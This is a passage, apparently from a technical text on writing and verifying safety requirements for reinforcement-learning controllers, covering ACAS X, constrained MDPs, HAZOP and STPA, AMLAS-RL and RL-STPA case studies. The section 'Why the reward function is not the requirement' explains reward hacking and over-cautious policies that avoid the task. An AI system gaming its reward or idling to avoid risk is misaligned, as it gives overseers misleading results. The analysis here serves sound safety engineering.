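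Task efficiency belongs in a safety requirement when the task has a deadline or uses up something that must not run out. The delivery vehicle has energy for only 250 time steps, so requiring it to arrive with energy left limits its journey time. If the vehicle runs out, somebody has to go into the arena to fetch it. Taking 200 steps instead of 150 is slower but no more dangerous, so a target of 150 steps belongs in the commercial specification.

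Needless caution is harder to spot because it can look like safety. In *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, Chen and Liu (2023) trained a simulated vehicle to cross a field of 50 moving obstacles. After repeated collisions, the ordinary RL policy learned to stay at the bottom of the field, where the obstacles couldn't reach it, and it crossed in only 2% of runs. Staying there did no harm in the simulation, but a car that stops in a fast lane or a pump that withholds a drug can injure someone. A safety requirement should limit needless caution where inaction is dangerous, or where people are likely to respond by ignoring the controller or turning it off.

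Response time nearly always belongs in a safety requirement, and the limit should apply to the slowest response, not the average. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers three metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. Memory use affects safety less directly, since a controller that doesn't fit on the approved hardware can't run there.

Sample efficiency usually doesn't belong in a safety requirement. Chen and Liu define it as the smallest amount of training data that gets the policy to a required level of performance:

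$$J^{\text{eff}}=\min |D|\quad\text{such that}\quad R(\text{Train}(D))\ge R_{\min}$$

Here *D* is the training data, *R* is the performance of the resulting policy and *R*_min is the required level. With a safety monitor correcting its actions, their agent needed 254 runs to reach that level, but only 26 when it also learned from the corrections. But the number of simulated runs used to train a frozen policy does not affect the people who work near it. Fast simulators also reduce the time needed to collect data. *CRAX* reports about a million simulated steps per second on two of its tasks.

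There are two exceptions. If the agent trains on the physical machine, every extra run exposes people and equipment to its mistakes. If engineers find a fault in a deployed policy, slow retraining means the fleet either stands idle or keeps running with the fault.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems in case air traffic control and the pilots fail to keep two aircraft apart. Regulators currently require one called TCAS, which has been in wide use since the mid-1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS uses hand-written rules that project each aircraft's path in a straight line. It issued more nuisance alerts as traffic grew denser,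 and the effects of changing its rules were hard to predict.

Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of scores. The designers calculated the table by writing collision avoidance as an MDP. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, the parts are:

- States: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. This last number stands in for the whole horizontal geometry, which keeps the table small.
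- Actions: the possible advisories, including none.
- Transition probabilities: the other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- Rewards: a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.

A method called *dynamic programming* then works backwards in time. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where the outcome of each state is known, and steps back to calculate the score of every action in every earlier state:

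$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The score *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the immediate reward plus the average score of the states *s*′ that might follow, assuming the best action in each. In flight, the sensors can't determine the exact state, so the tracking software supplies several possible states with a weight for each. The computer uses those weights to average each action's scores and picks the action with the highest average.

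ACAS X is closely related to RL but isn't RL, because its designers wrote down the probabilities and calculated these scores from them, whereas an RL agent has to estimate the scores by trial and error. Both have the same objective and the same problem of choosing the rewards. Katz and colleagues note that other researchers have tried deep RL for collision avoidance, but describe such techniques as often brittle.

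In a simplified example with three actions, the best policy gives no advisory in some states where a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would help and an alert would only add a penalty. The policy also waits when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some distance apart, because it is not yet clear which will end up higher.

### How the designers traded collision risk against alerts

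The ratio between the penalties determines how readily the system alerts. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If we ignore later decisions, an advisory is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 1,000. Doubling the advisory penalty raises that threshold to 2 in 1,000, so pilots receive fewer alerts but face a higher risk of collision.

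Penalizing alerts can improve safety, because an advisory only works if the pilot follows it, and false alarms may lead pilots to ignore it. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, which leaves 12.5% of the original risk. If false alarms led pilots to ignore one advisory in five, the remaining risk would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%. Even a flawless system would leave 20% of the risk if pilots ignored it that often, compared with 12.5% for TCAS with pilots who always comply.

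The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, but ignoring an advisory can be fatal. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic control instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. They went against the advisory because of the conflicting instruction, not because of a history of false alarms.

To measure safety, engineers count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The *risk ratio* is the probability of such an event with the system divided by the probability without it. They also count alerts, alerts in harmless encounters, and reversals, in which the system tells a pilot to go one way and then the other. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce a comparison from simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory:

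| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, model built from US radar data | 2.18 | 1.74 | −20% |
| The same, second set of encounters | 4.36 | 3.63 | −17% |
| The same, third set of encounters | 411 | 187 | −54% |
| Alerts in 293,101 encounters, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| Alerts in 175,184 encounters between level aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 14,912 | 9,919 | −33% |
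| Encounters in which the aircraft crossed in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 | −51% |
| Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |

ACAS Xa did better than TCAS on every measure, so the designers didn't have to accept more collisions to get fewer alerts. They could improve both because TCAS was some way from the best achievable balance. Once a system reaches that balance, improving one measure makes another worse. Lee and colleagues therefore list the need for an acceptable alert rate, along with sensor noise and slow pilot responses, among the reasons why the risk cannot fall to zero. The safety improvement also varies a lot between the three sets of encounters, so a single percentage would be misleading.

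Finding the right penalties took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues say such trials mainly aim to ensure that the alerts are acceptable in ordinary operations, which simulated pilots cannot judge. The trial led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts, the milder warnings that come before an advisory.

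### Why engineers compressed the tables into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its horizontal table covers 120 million combinations of seven state variables. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores changed smoothly brought it down to just over 2 gigabytes. A modern computer could hold that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and the team wanted less than 120 megabytes so the system could run on existing equipment.

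A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes. It disagreed with the table about the best advisory in 2% of states and took 50 times as long to run. The system has to produce a new advisory every second with up to 30 other aircraft nearby, which can require hundreds of network calculations. Each took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and aircraft computers are slower. A pilot climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second, so a four-second delay can use up the 100 feet that separates a near mid-air collision from a miss.

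Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, each for one part of the table, and using only the relevant one at each step. This ran slightly faster than the table. They compared the versions in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
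| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks alerted less often, but near mid-air collisions rose by 25%, a trade-off that was not visible in the TCAS comparison. The team then changed the training data to make it easier to learn and to reflect the system's in-flight adjustments to the scores. The final networks matched the table on safety, since a gap of about 21 near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters could easily be chance. They still reversed their advice about 16% more often than the table, which Julian and colleagues call a slight increase.

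These networks were a research result, and Julian and colleagues noted that no certified safety-critical aircraft system had used neural networks before. The ACAS Xu networks later became a standard test case for methods that prove properties of networks. Some research uses open-source versions called HCAS and VCAS. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes, so findings about them may not apply to the real system. Other engineers avoid networks. For instance, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table as a compact graph of yes-or-no tests.

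### Constrained MDPs and Lagrangian training

The designers of ACAS X had to keep adjusting penalties until the risk and the alert rate both came out right. A constrained MDP lets designers state such limits directly. The agent receives a *cost* as well as a reward at each step, and the limit *d* applies to the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

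Here *J*_r is the expected return and *J*_c is the expected total cost. Researchers usually discount both in the same way. For the delivery vehicle, the cost could be 1 for every step in an unsafe zone, with *d* = 20. The designers would no longer have to guess that each such step is worth a penalty of 0.1.

The most common way to train a policy under such a limit is to turn the constraint into a penalty whose size changes during training. The size is a number *λ*, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the problem becomes

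$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, set out the usual procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update two critics. One estimates the future reward of an action, *Q*_r, and the other its future cost, *Q*_c.
3. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher value of *Q*_r − *λQ*_c.
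4. Adjust the multiplier: *λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(estimated cost − *d*)), where *η* is a small step size.

The multiplier *λ* sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Suppose *λ* is 0.5, *η* is 0.01 and the limit is 25. If the policy's cost is 45, *λ* rises to 0.7, which penalizes high-cost actions more heavily. If the cost then drops to 15, *λ* falls to 0.6.

Once the policy is within the limit, the penalty weight falls, reward starts to dominate again, and the policy drifts back over the limit. Training can go back and forth like this for a long time, so a developer who stops at the wrong moment may get an unsafe policy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SAC-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, finished training on a simulated running robot with an average cost of 195, against a limit of 25.

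Their own method adds a second penalty. When the cost critic predicts that an action will break the limit, the method tries small random changes to that action, looking for one with a lower predicted cost. The penalty pulls the policy towards that safer action, and its multiplier never falls. On the same robot, one version of the method finished with a cost of zero in every reported run. The method still depends on the critic's predictions, which can be wrong.

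### What a limit on average cost allows

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 250 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 25, so it satisfies a limit of 25 even though one run in ten has ten times that cost. The training algorithm doesn't raise the multiplier, because the average is within the limit. If the cost measures time in an unsafe zone, the cargo is ruined in one run out of ten.

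This happens in practice. On a task in which a simulated robot has to press buttons, Liu and colleagues report an average cost of 16.5 for the Lagrangian method TD3-Lag, with a standard deviation of 29.4. If every run had cost between 0 and 25, an average of 16.5 would allow a standard deviation of at most 11.8. Some runs must therefore have exceeded 25. The same calculation shows that their own method also had runs over the limit on this task, although its averages were 14.4 and 8.8 in its two versions and the limit was 25. (For the 8.8 version, the figures don't settle the matter, since its standard deviation was only 8.5.)

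Gu and colleagues describe an alternative that limits the probability of a costly run:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t\le d\Big)\ge\eta$$

Here *c*_t is the cost at step *t*, and *η* is now the required probability. With *η* = 0.95, this constraint rejects the policy above, which stays within the limit in only 90% of runs. But it ignores how far the bad runs exceed the limit, so a cost of 2,500 counts the same as a cost of 26. A limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst runs, accounts for this. For the policy above, the average cost over the worst 10% of runs is 250.

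Discounting can also hide costs. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 300 keeps only about 5% of its weight, so a policy could meet a discounted limit in training while incurring most of its cost late in the run. An average cost, like an average return, can also hide poor results in one operating cell. The *CRAX* definition avoids this in principle by applying the limit to every starting state, but its experiments compare the limit with an average over 128 runs.

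### How much return does a constraint cost?

*CRAX* compares seven safe RL methods with PPO, which ignores costs, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25. These are the results for five of the methods and PPO:

| Method | Safe, out of 24 combinations of task and level | Highest return of any safe method |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 3 | 2 |
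| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit most reliably but rarely had the best return. P3O had the best return most often but broke the limit on seven of the 24, and no method was best on both measures. Subtracting costs from the reward worked on only half, which supports stating the limit explicitly, although a better-chosen penalty might have done better.

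A controller can be made safer with little loss of performance. In one example run of a navigation task, the PPO controller drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while the CRPO controller went around most of them and reached 31. In a task that rewards circling at a set distance, the PPO controller spent the whole run outside the permitted area, so obeying the limit required a completely different route.

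Poor training settings cause some of the loss in return that seems to come from safety constraints. *CRAX* reports that changing one general setting, which controls how far PPO's policy can move in each update, raised the returns of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Constraint costs for most of the methods stayed close to the limit across a wide range of settings. An engineer who compared methods before this change could have concluded that safety constraints reduced the return by more than half.

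Liu and colleagues lowered the cost limit on a navigation task from 25 to 5. The return of TD3-Lag fell by about 3%, and that of their own TD3-based method by about 5%. Their SAC-based method lost 27%, with large differences between runs. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more than the fivefold reduction in the limit. Their methods also tended to stay far below the limit. Under the limit of 25, the two versions had average costs of 12.6 and 9.6 on this task. They may be needlessly cautious, perhaps because the second penalty never weakens.

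For some hazards, no safety violation is acceptable. Gu and colleagues warn that setting the violation limit to zero can ruin a policy's return, since the agent may learn to do very little. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero anyway and evaluates methods on both their probability of being safe and their return, which at least shows clearly when a policy is safe only because it has stopped doing the task. Another approach is to leave the constraint out of the training objective and use a separate filter to block unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such filters can match or beat the performance of constrained methods, provided they don't block too many safe actions.

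## How are the requirements derived and written down?

To set limits such as 20 time steps in an unsafe zone or a cost of 25, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent. They work out which conditions could cause it, how the controller could bring those conditions about, and how often that can be allowed to happen. They then write the result as a statement that a test can show to be false. "The controller shall keep the level safe" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether the controller passed, even with the same test record.

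In an invented example, an RL controller operates the inlet and outlet valves of a heated vessel in a chemical plant. Liquid flows in and out during each four-hour batch. If the level reaches 4.5 metres, hot liquid escapes through a vent onto a walkway. If it drops to 1.5 metres, the heating coil is exposed and can start a fire. The engineers want the controller to keep the level between 2 and 4 metres, which leaves a half-metre margin at each end for a separate safety switch to cut off the inflow and the heater.

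### Searching for hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each function of the system with a list of guide words. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) gives "too much", "less", "too fast" and "unintended" as examples. For the vessel, "too much inflow" leads to an overflow and "less inflow" to an exposed coil. A valve that "closes too fast" sends a pressure surge down the pipe and can burst it, a hazard unrelated to the level. The plant therefore uses valves that take 12 seconds to close, whatever the controller commands. The level keeps rising while the inlet valve closes.

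Nancy Leveson's *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) examines commands and feedback instead of individual functions. It can find accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the method with an unmanned aircraft that lands itself. The analysts first look for *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to a hazard in some situation. One example is abandoning a landing when there is too little fuel for another attempt.

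They then ask why the software might do that. In the example, the software estimates from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude that the crosswind is too strong, and follows a rule to abort at once. The designers left out a wind measurement at the landing site because they considered it redundant. A remote operator could force the aircraft to land, but has heard that the wind on the ground is fine, so expects a normal landing. When the aircraft aborts, the operator may simply request another landing, which the software will also abort.

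STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. For the command to close the vessel's inlet valve, they could be:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The level is rising past 3.8 m and the controller leaves the valve open |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The level is 2.1 m with the outlet open, and the controller closes the inlet |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller waits until 3.95 m, and the level passes 4 m while the valve closes |
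| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller reopens the valve at 3.9 m and the level starts rising again |

Analysts could read the code of a hand-written controller to see when each of these might happen, but a learned policy has no such code. Bowers and Thomas applied STPA to the XQ-58A, a large US military drone, before deep RL agents flew it in July 2023. The team assumed that the agent might do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around it would be enough.

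They found three weaknesses. First, the limiters kept each command within a minimum and maximum but allowed dangerous combinations of commands. The limiters also didn't account for earlier commands, so they couldn't stop an oscillation from growing. Second, the speed and altitude limits for switching off the agent were hard to change, so testers couldn't try the switch-off without flying the aircraft to its real limits. Third, the remote pilot's display could read "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

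All three findings concern the equipment around the policy, so retraining the policy would not have fixed any of them. The team found them after the design was final and had to rely partly on extra test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend carrying out STPA during design.

### Dividing the operating domain into cells

The vessel handles liquids from thin to thick, and the supply pressure varies from steady to surging. Both affect how the liquid level responds to a valve, so the engineers split each into three ranges, which gives nine operating cells.

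If a requirement isn't set for each cell, a controller can meet it by doing well in common conditions, even if it does badly in rare ones. Suppose the plant runs 1,000 batches a year and allows the level to leave its range in one batch in 10,000. A controller never fails in eight of the nine cells. In the ninth, with thick liquid and surging pressure, it fails in one batch in 100, but only 1% of batches fall in that cell. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so it passes. If the plant then spends a month making only thick products while the supply is surging, it will run about 83 batches in the ninth cell and should expect nearly one failure that month, instead of the one every ten years that the engineers had planned for.

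The cells should depend on conditions that the controller can't influence, such as liquid thickness and supply pressure. If "level above 3.5 metres" were a cell, one policy might enter it in every batch and another in hardly any, so the two would face different tests. Engineers also need to know how often each cell occurs at a particular site (the *operational profile*). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning* (2023) uses such a profile to estimate the reliability of classifiers. For a controller, engineers can use the profile to estimate the plant's total risk, but they should not use it to excuse a failure in a rare cell.

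### Why the reward function is not the requirement

The reward function is not a substitute for a specification, even though it already puts numbers on what the designers want. A requirement separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, whereas a reward allows good results to make up for bad ones. Suppose the vessel's controller earns 1 point for each second the level is in range and loses 100 points if the level ever leaves it. A perfect four-hour batch earns 14,400 points, so an overflow reduces the return by less than 1%. The policy could more than recover that loss by making the batch last two minutes longer.

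This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high return through behaviour that its designers did not want. The reward in Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle study leaves room for it too. At each step, the vehicle earns a constant *β* times the reduction in its distance *D* from the goal. Leaving aside discounting and penalties, the total over a mission of *T* steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)=\beta\,(D_0-D_T)$$

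because all the distances in between cancel out. The total depends only on where the vehicle starts and where it ends up. A vehicle that stops just short of the goal earns almost as much as one that arrives, and a slow vehicle earns as much as a fast one. Discounting makes early progress worth slightly more but adds no bonus for arriving.

The test results suggest that this might matter. In 500 random missions, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.8% and hit the obstacle in 5.4%, so it must have run out of energy in the remaining 33.8%. In the developers' own tests, successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the original 250 units of energy left, which means they took about 89 steps. The vehicle is probably getting stuck, since it needs about 89 steps when it succeeds but fails to arrive in 250 on a third of missions. Imrie and colleagues do not analyse the missions in which it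 ran out of energy, so the reward is only one possible cause. Another is that the vehicle can't detect how much energy it has left.

Rising accumulated reward is weak evidence of safety. In an experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block, with a penalty for hitting a wall. Its accumulated reward increased during training, but the car was still crashing at the end. The experiment kept the safety specification, to avoid hitting the walls, separate from the reward. Imrie and colleagues likewise want verification to use problem-specific measures and to concentrate on potentially unsafe situations.

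Engineers can still use the requirements to design the reward. In the vehicle study, they told the RL team that avoiding unsafe zones and the obstacle could conflict with reaching the goal. The requirement to arrive with energy left did not conflict with reaching the goal. Knowing which requirements conflict helps the RL team decide which limits need a penalty or a separate cost.

### Three ways to write a requirement as a formula

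A sentence in plain English can have two meanings without anybody noticing. *Temporal logic* reduces this risk by giving precise definitions to words such as "always" and "eventually". *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds probabilities and suits systems that move between states in steps. The delivery vehicle loses one of its 250 units of energy at each step, so it has to arrive within 249 steps to have any left. In PCTL, a requirement that it do so with a probability of at least 0.6 is

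$$P_{\ge 0.6}\big[\,F^{\le 249}\ \text{goal}\,\big]$$

where *F* means "at some point in the future" and the superscript sets the deadline.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) describes quantities that vary continuously, such as the level *h*(*t*) in the vessel. With time in seconds, the requirement to stay in range for a whole batch is

$$G_{[0,\,14400]}\big(2\le h(t)\le 4\big)$$

where *G* means "at every moment in this period". An STL formula also gives each run a score, called its *robustness*. For this formula, the score is the smallest distance between the level and either limit, and it is negative if the level goes out of range. A batch that stays between 2.3 and 3.6 metres scores 0.3, and one that peaks at 4.1 scores −0.1. Engineers can use the scores to find near misses, or to search for conditions that bring the score close to zero.

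The STL formula applies to one batch and doesn't limit how often batches may fail. A *chance constraint* does. The limit on the probability of a costly run in the previous section was one example, and for the vessel it becomes

$$\Pr\big(2\le h(t)\le 4\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,14400]\ \big|\ \text{cell } c\big)\ge 0.9999\quad\text{for every cell } c$$

The "for all" is inside the probability, so 9,999 batches in 10,000 must stay in range from start to finish. If the engineers had required a probability of 0.9999 at each second, and failures at different seconds were independent, only about 24% of batches would stay in range throughout, because 0.9999 to the power of 14,400 is about 0.24. In practice, failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher, but this weaker requirement would not guarantee that.

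A formula makes a requirement precise, but the numbers in it can still be wrong.

### A full set of requirements for the vessel

The engineers can work out the failure probability from the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose they will accept one injury from this hazard in 10,000 years. The separate safety switch fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and somebody is close enough to be hurt in one accident out of ten. With 1,000 batches a year and a probability *p* that the level leaves its range in a batch, the expected number of injuries per year is

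$$1000\times p\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}=p$$

so *p* can be at most 1 in 10,000. This relies on the switch and the controller failing independently. If both get their readings from the same level sensor, one faulty sensor could disable them together, and the calculation would be worthless.

The limit on the controller's response time follows from the physical design. At most 50 litres a second can enter the vessel, even during a surge. Its floor area is 5 square metres, so the level rises by up to 1 centimetre a second and takes at least 20 seconds to get from 3.8 to 4 metres. The inlet takes 12 seconds to close, and the engineers cautiously assume that it lets in the full flow throughout. The sensor reading can be 2 seconds late and 3 centimetres too low, and the low reading can delay detection by another 3 seconds. That leaves 3 seconds for the controller, and the engineers set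 the limit at 1 second for margin.

Here are the resulting requirements:

| | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | In every cell, the probability that the true level goes below 2 m or above 4 m at any time in a batch is at most 1 in 10,000 | Accepted risk of injury |
| V2 | Whenever the measured level reaches 3.8 m, the controller orders the inlet to close within 1 second and doesn't reopen it until the level is below 3.7 m. The same applies to the outlet at 2.2 m and 2.3 m | Time the vessel takes to reach the limit |
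| V3 | In every cell, at least 99% of batches process their full quantity of liquid within 4 hours | A controller that does nothing would pass V1 |
| V4 | In every cell, the average pump energy per completed batch is no more than 105% of what the existing controller uses under the same disturbances | Running cost |
| V5 | If the liquid or supply pressure goes outside the nine cells, the RL controller hands over to the existing controller within 1 second | Tests cover only the operating domain |

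V1 and V3 belong together because a policy that closed both valves and left the level at 3 metres for four hours would meet V1 and use no pump energy, but it would make no product. V1 refers to the true level, so the testers need a second, more accurate gauge. Otherwise a faulty sensor could make an overflowing vessel appear to pass.

A controller that failed only V4 would be expensive to run but no more dangerous, so V4 is not a safety requirement. The engineers compare the learned controller's energy use with the existing controller's because nobody knows the minimum energy a batch needs. They must test both on the same recorded changes in pressure and thickness, or one could look efficient only because its conditions were easier.

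V2 partly specifies what the policy should do, whereas V1 applies to the overall result. V2 can therefore rule out a cleverer solution, such as opening the outlet further instead of closing the inlet. But testers can check V2 directly on each batch, without waiting for a rare overflow.

### The delivery vehicle, stage by stage

The delivery vehicle study shows what happens when a team carries requirements through a complete process. AMLAS, the method it adapts, has six stages, and each produces part of a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, intend developers to carry them out alongside development and to return to earlier stages when a result is unsatisfactory. The version for RL, AMLAS-RL, went like this:

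| Stage | What the teams produced |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the vehicle and arena, and three safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements for the learned component | The same three requirements, because the policy has complete control of the vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Separate plans for training, the developers' tests and independent verification |
| 4. Model learning | A reward function, a trained policy and the results of the developers' tests |
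| 5. Model verification | Two sets of test missions and a mathematical check |
| 6. Deployment | Only a plan, because the policy failed in stage 5 |

Of the three requirements given earlier, SR1 sets a minimum probability of 0.6 that the vehicle arrives with energy left, SR2 bars the vehicle from being in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps, and SR3 limits the probability of a collision to 0.1. The 0.6 in SR1 reflects how often the owners need the vehicle to succeed, and no hazard analysis supports it.

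One team built the policy and another verified it. The developers tested the policy on 1,000 missions with objects in random positions, judged that it met all three requirements, and passed it on. (Their reported collision rate of 7.56% cannot be exact for 1,000 missions, since it would mean 75.6 collisions.)

The developers hadn't seen the verification team's plan, so they couldn't tune the policy to that team's tests. This helped when tests that started near the obstacle exposed a weakness that the developers' random missions had not.

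As a further check, the verification team ran 5,000 missions to estimate how the vehicle moves between the states of a simplified model. Each state recorded the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and unsafe zones. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability of each outcome from the model, a technique known as *model checking*. These are the results from all the methods:

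| | Developers' tests | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

For SR1, the results are so close to 60% that chance could decide whether the vehicle passes. Model checking gives roughly the same results as the random missions, which suggests the simplified model is reasonable. But model checking doesn't show how the vehicle performs when it starts near the obstacle, because it gives one figure for all missions together.

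Imrie and colleagues conclude that the process should go back to stage 3. If the policy had passed, stage 6 would have tested whole deliveries, including the tasks before and after the drive. The team also planned to record the sequence of events before any crash. If the vehicle failed at that stage, they might add a mechanism that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones.

The process worked in the sense that the policy did not go into use. But several problems with the requirements themselves got through all five stages:

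- SR2 doesn't say whether the 20 steps are for one visit or the whole mission. The HAZOP had found a danger from about 20 steps *in total*. Under the looser reading, a vehicle could spend 15 steps in each of three zones and pass.
- SR2 has no safety margin. It allows exactly 20 steps, but the HAZOP puts the danger at "around 20 timesteps or more".
- Model checking had the same weakness as the tests, because it compared SR2's limit for each mission with an average. The simplified model couldn't have checked SR2 properly as it stood, because it did not keep a running count of the steps in unsafe zones.
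- As printed, SR3 attaches the probability of 0.1 to *not* colliding. Someone could read this as requiring the vehicle to avoid collisions only 10% of the time.

The formulas have another problem besides the swapped codes for "collided" and "reached the goal". One formula counts steps in unsafe zones until the vehicle reaches the state apparently meant to be the goal. Under PRISM's usual rules, this count is infinite if some missions never reach that state, and about 40% of missions never reach the goal. The reported figure of 17.52 therefore probably comes from a different formula.

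The team could have caught the swapped codes with a simple test: write out one successful mission and one crash by hand, then check each formula against both. The crash would have satisfied the formulas, exposing the mistake. Engineers should run this test on every formal requirement, because the checking program can't detect when a formula differs from what they meant.

A better version of SR2 would be: "On at least 99% of missions in each operating cell, the vehicle spends no more than 15 time steps in total inside unsafe zones." The 99% and 15 are examples, and the real values would depend on the cargo. This version specifies what to count, over what period, and how many missions may fail.

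### How a hazard analysis led to a wind limit for a drone

AMLAS-RL sets its requirements before training, whereas *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies its hazard analysis to an existing policy. Because a neural network can't be split into separate functions, *RL-STPA* divides the mission into phases and tests the whole policy in each. Its example is a simulated delivery drone that must fly through a forest and land. The three phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

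The analysis begins with four losses: injury to a person, damage to property, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. It then lists three hazards: the drone could get too close to an obstacle, fail to reach its destination, or fail to recover from an extreme manoeuvre. The first hazard leads to a requirement that the drone stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. A second requirement is that if the drone does get closer, something must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

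After training the policy for 20 million time steps, they use *perturbation tests*, which repeat a task while changing one or more conditions. The method allows for sensor noise, fog, and motors that respond late or inexactly, among other things. The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees during obstacle avoidance. The drone flew past a single tree 20 times at each wind speed:

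| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

They examined the flight paths in 9 m/s wind and attributed most failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the policy is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training.

The limit is useful because it gives operators a specific wind condition to check before take-off, but the evidence doesn't show that the drone is safe within it. Even with no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues count those flights as successes because the drone didn't hit the tree, but they list getting that close as their first hazard and wrote a requirement to prevent it. The policy therefore fails that requirement in the easiest conditions. The drone also failed one flight in 20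 in a 4.5 m/s wind, and two in 20 around a cluster of three trees with no wind.

The published tests do not include landing, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues tested drone landing in a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2026). They found that failure rates rose by up to 60% under realistic conditions if the policy lacked suitable training.

RL-STPA then uses the failures to improve the policy. The researchers planned 3 million further training steps at each wind speed and a new penalty for getting too close to obstacles, but they have not yet published the results. This is a natural fix, but it makes repeating the same tests less useful, because a policy trained at 9 m/s may do well at that speed and still fail at 12 m/s. AMLAS-RL avoids this problem at first by hiding the verification plan from the developers, but they learn part of it when they find out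 why their policy failed. With either method, the team needs new tests after each round of retraining.

### What an assurance case adds to a list of passed tests

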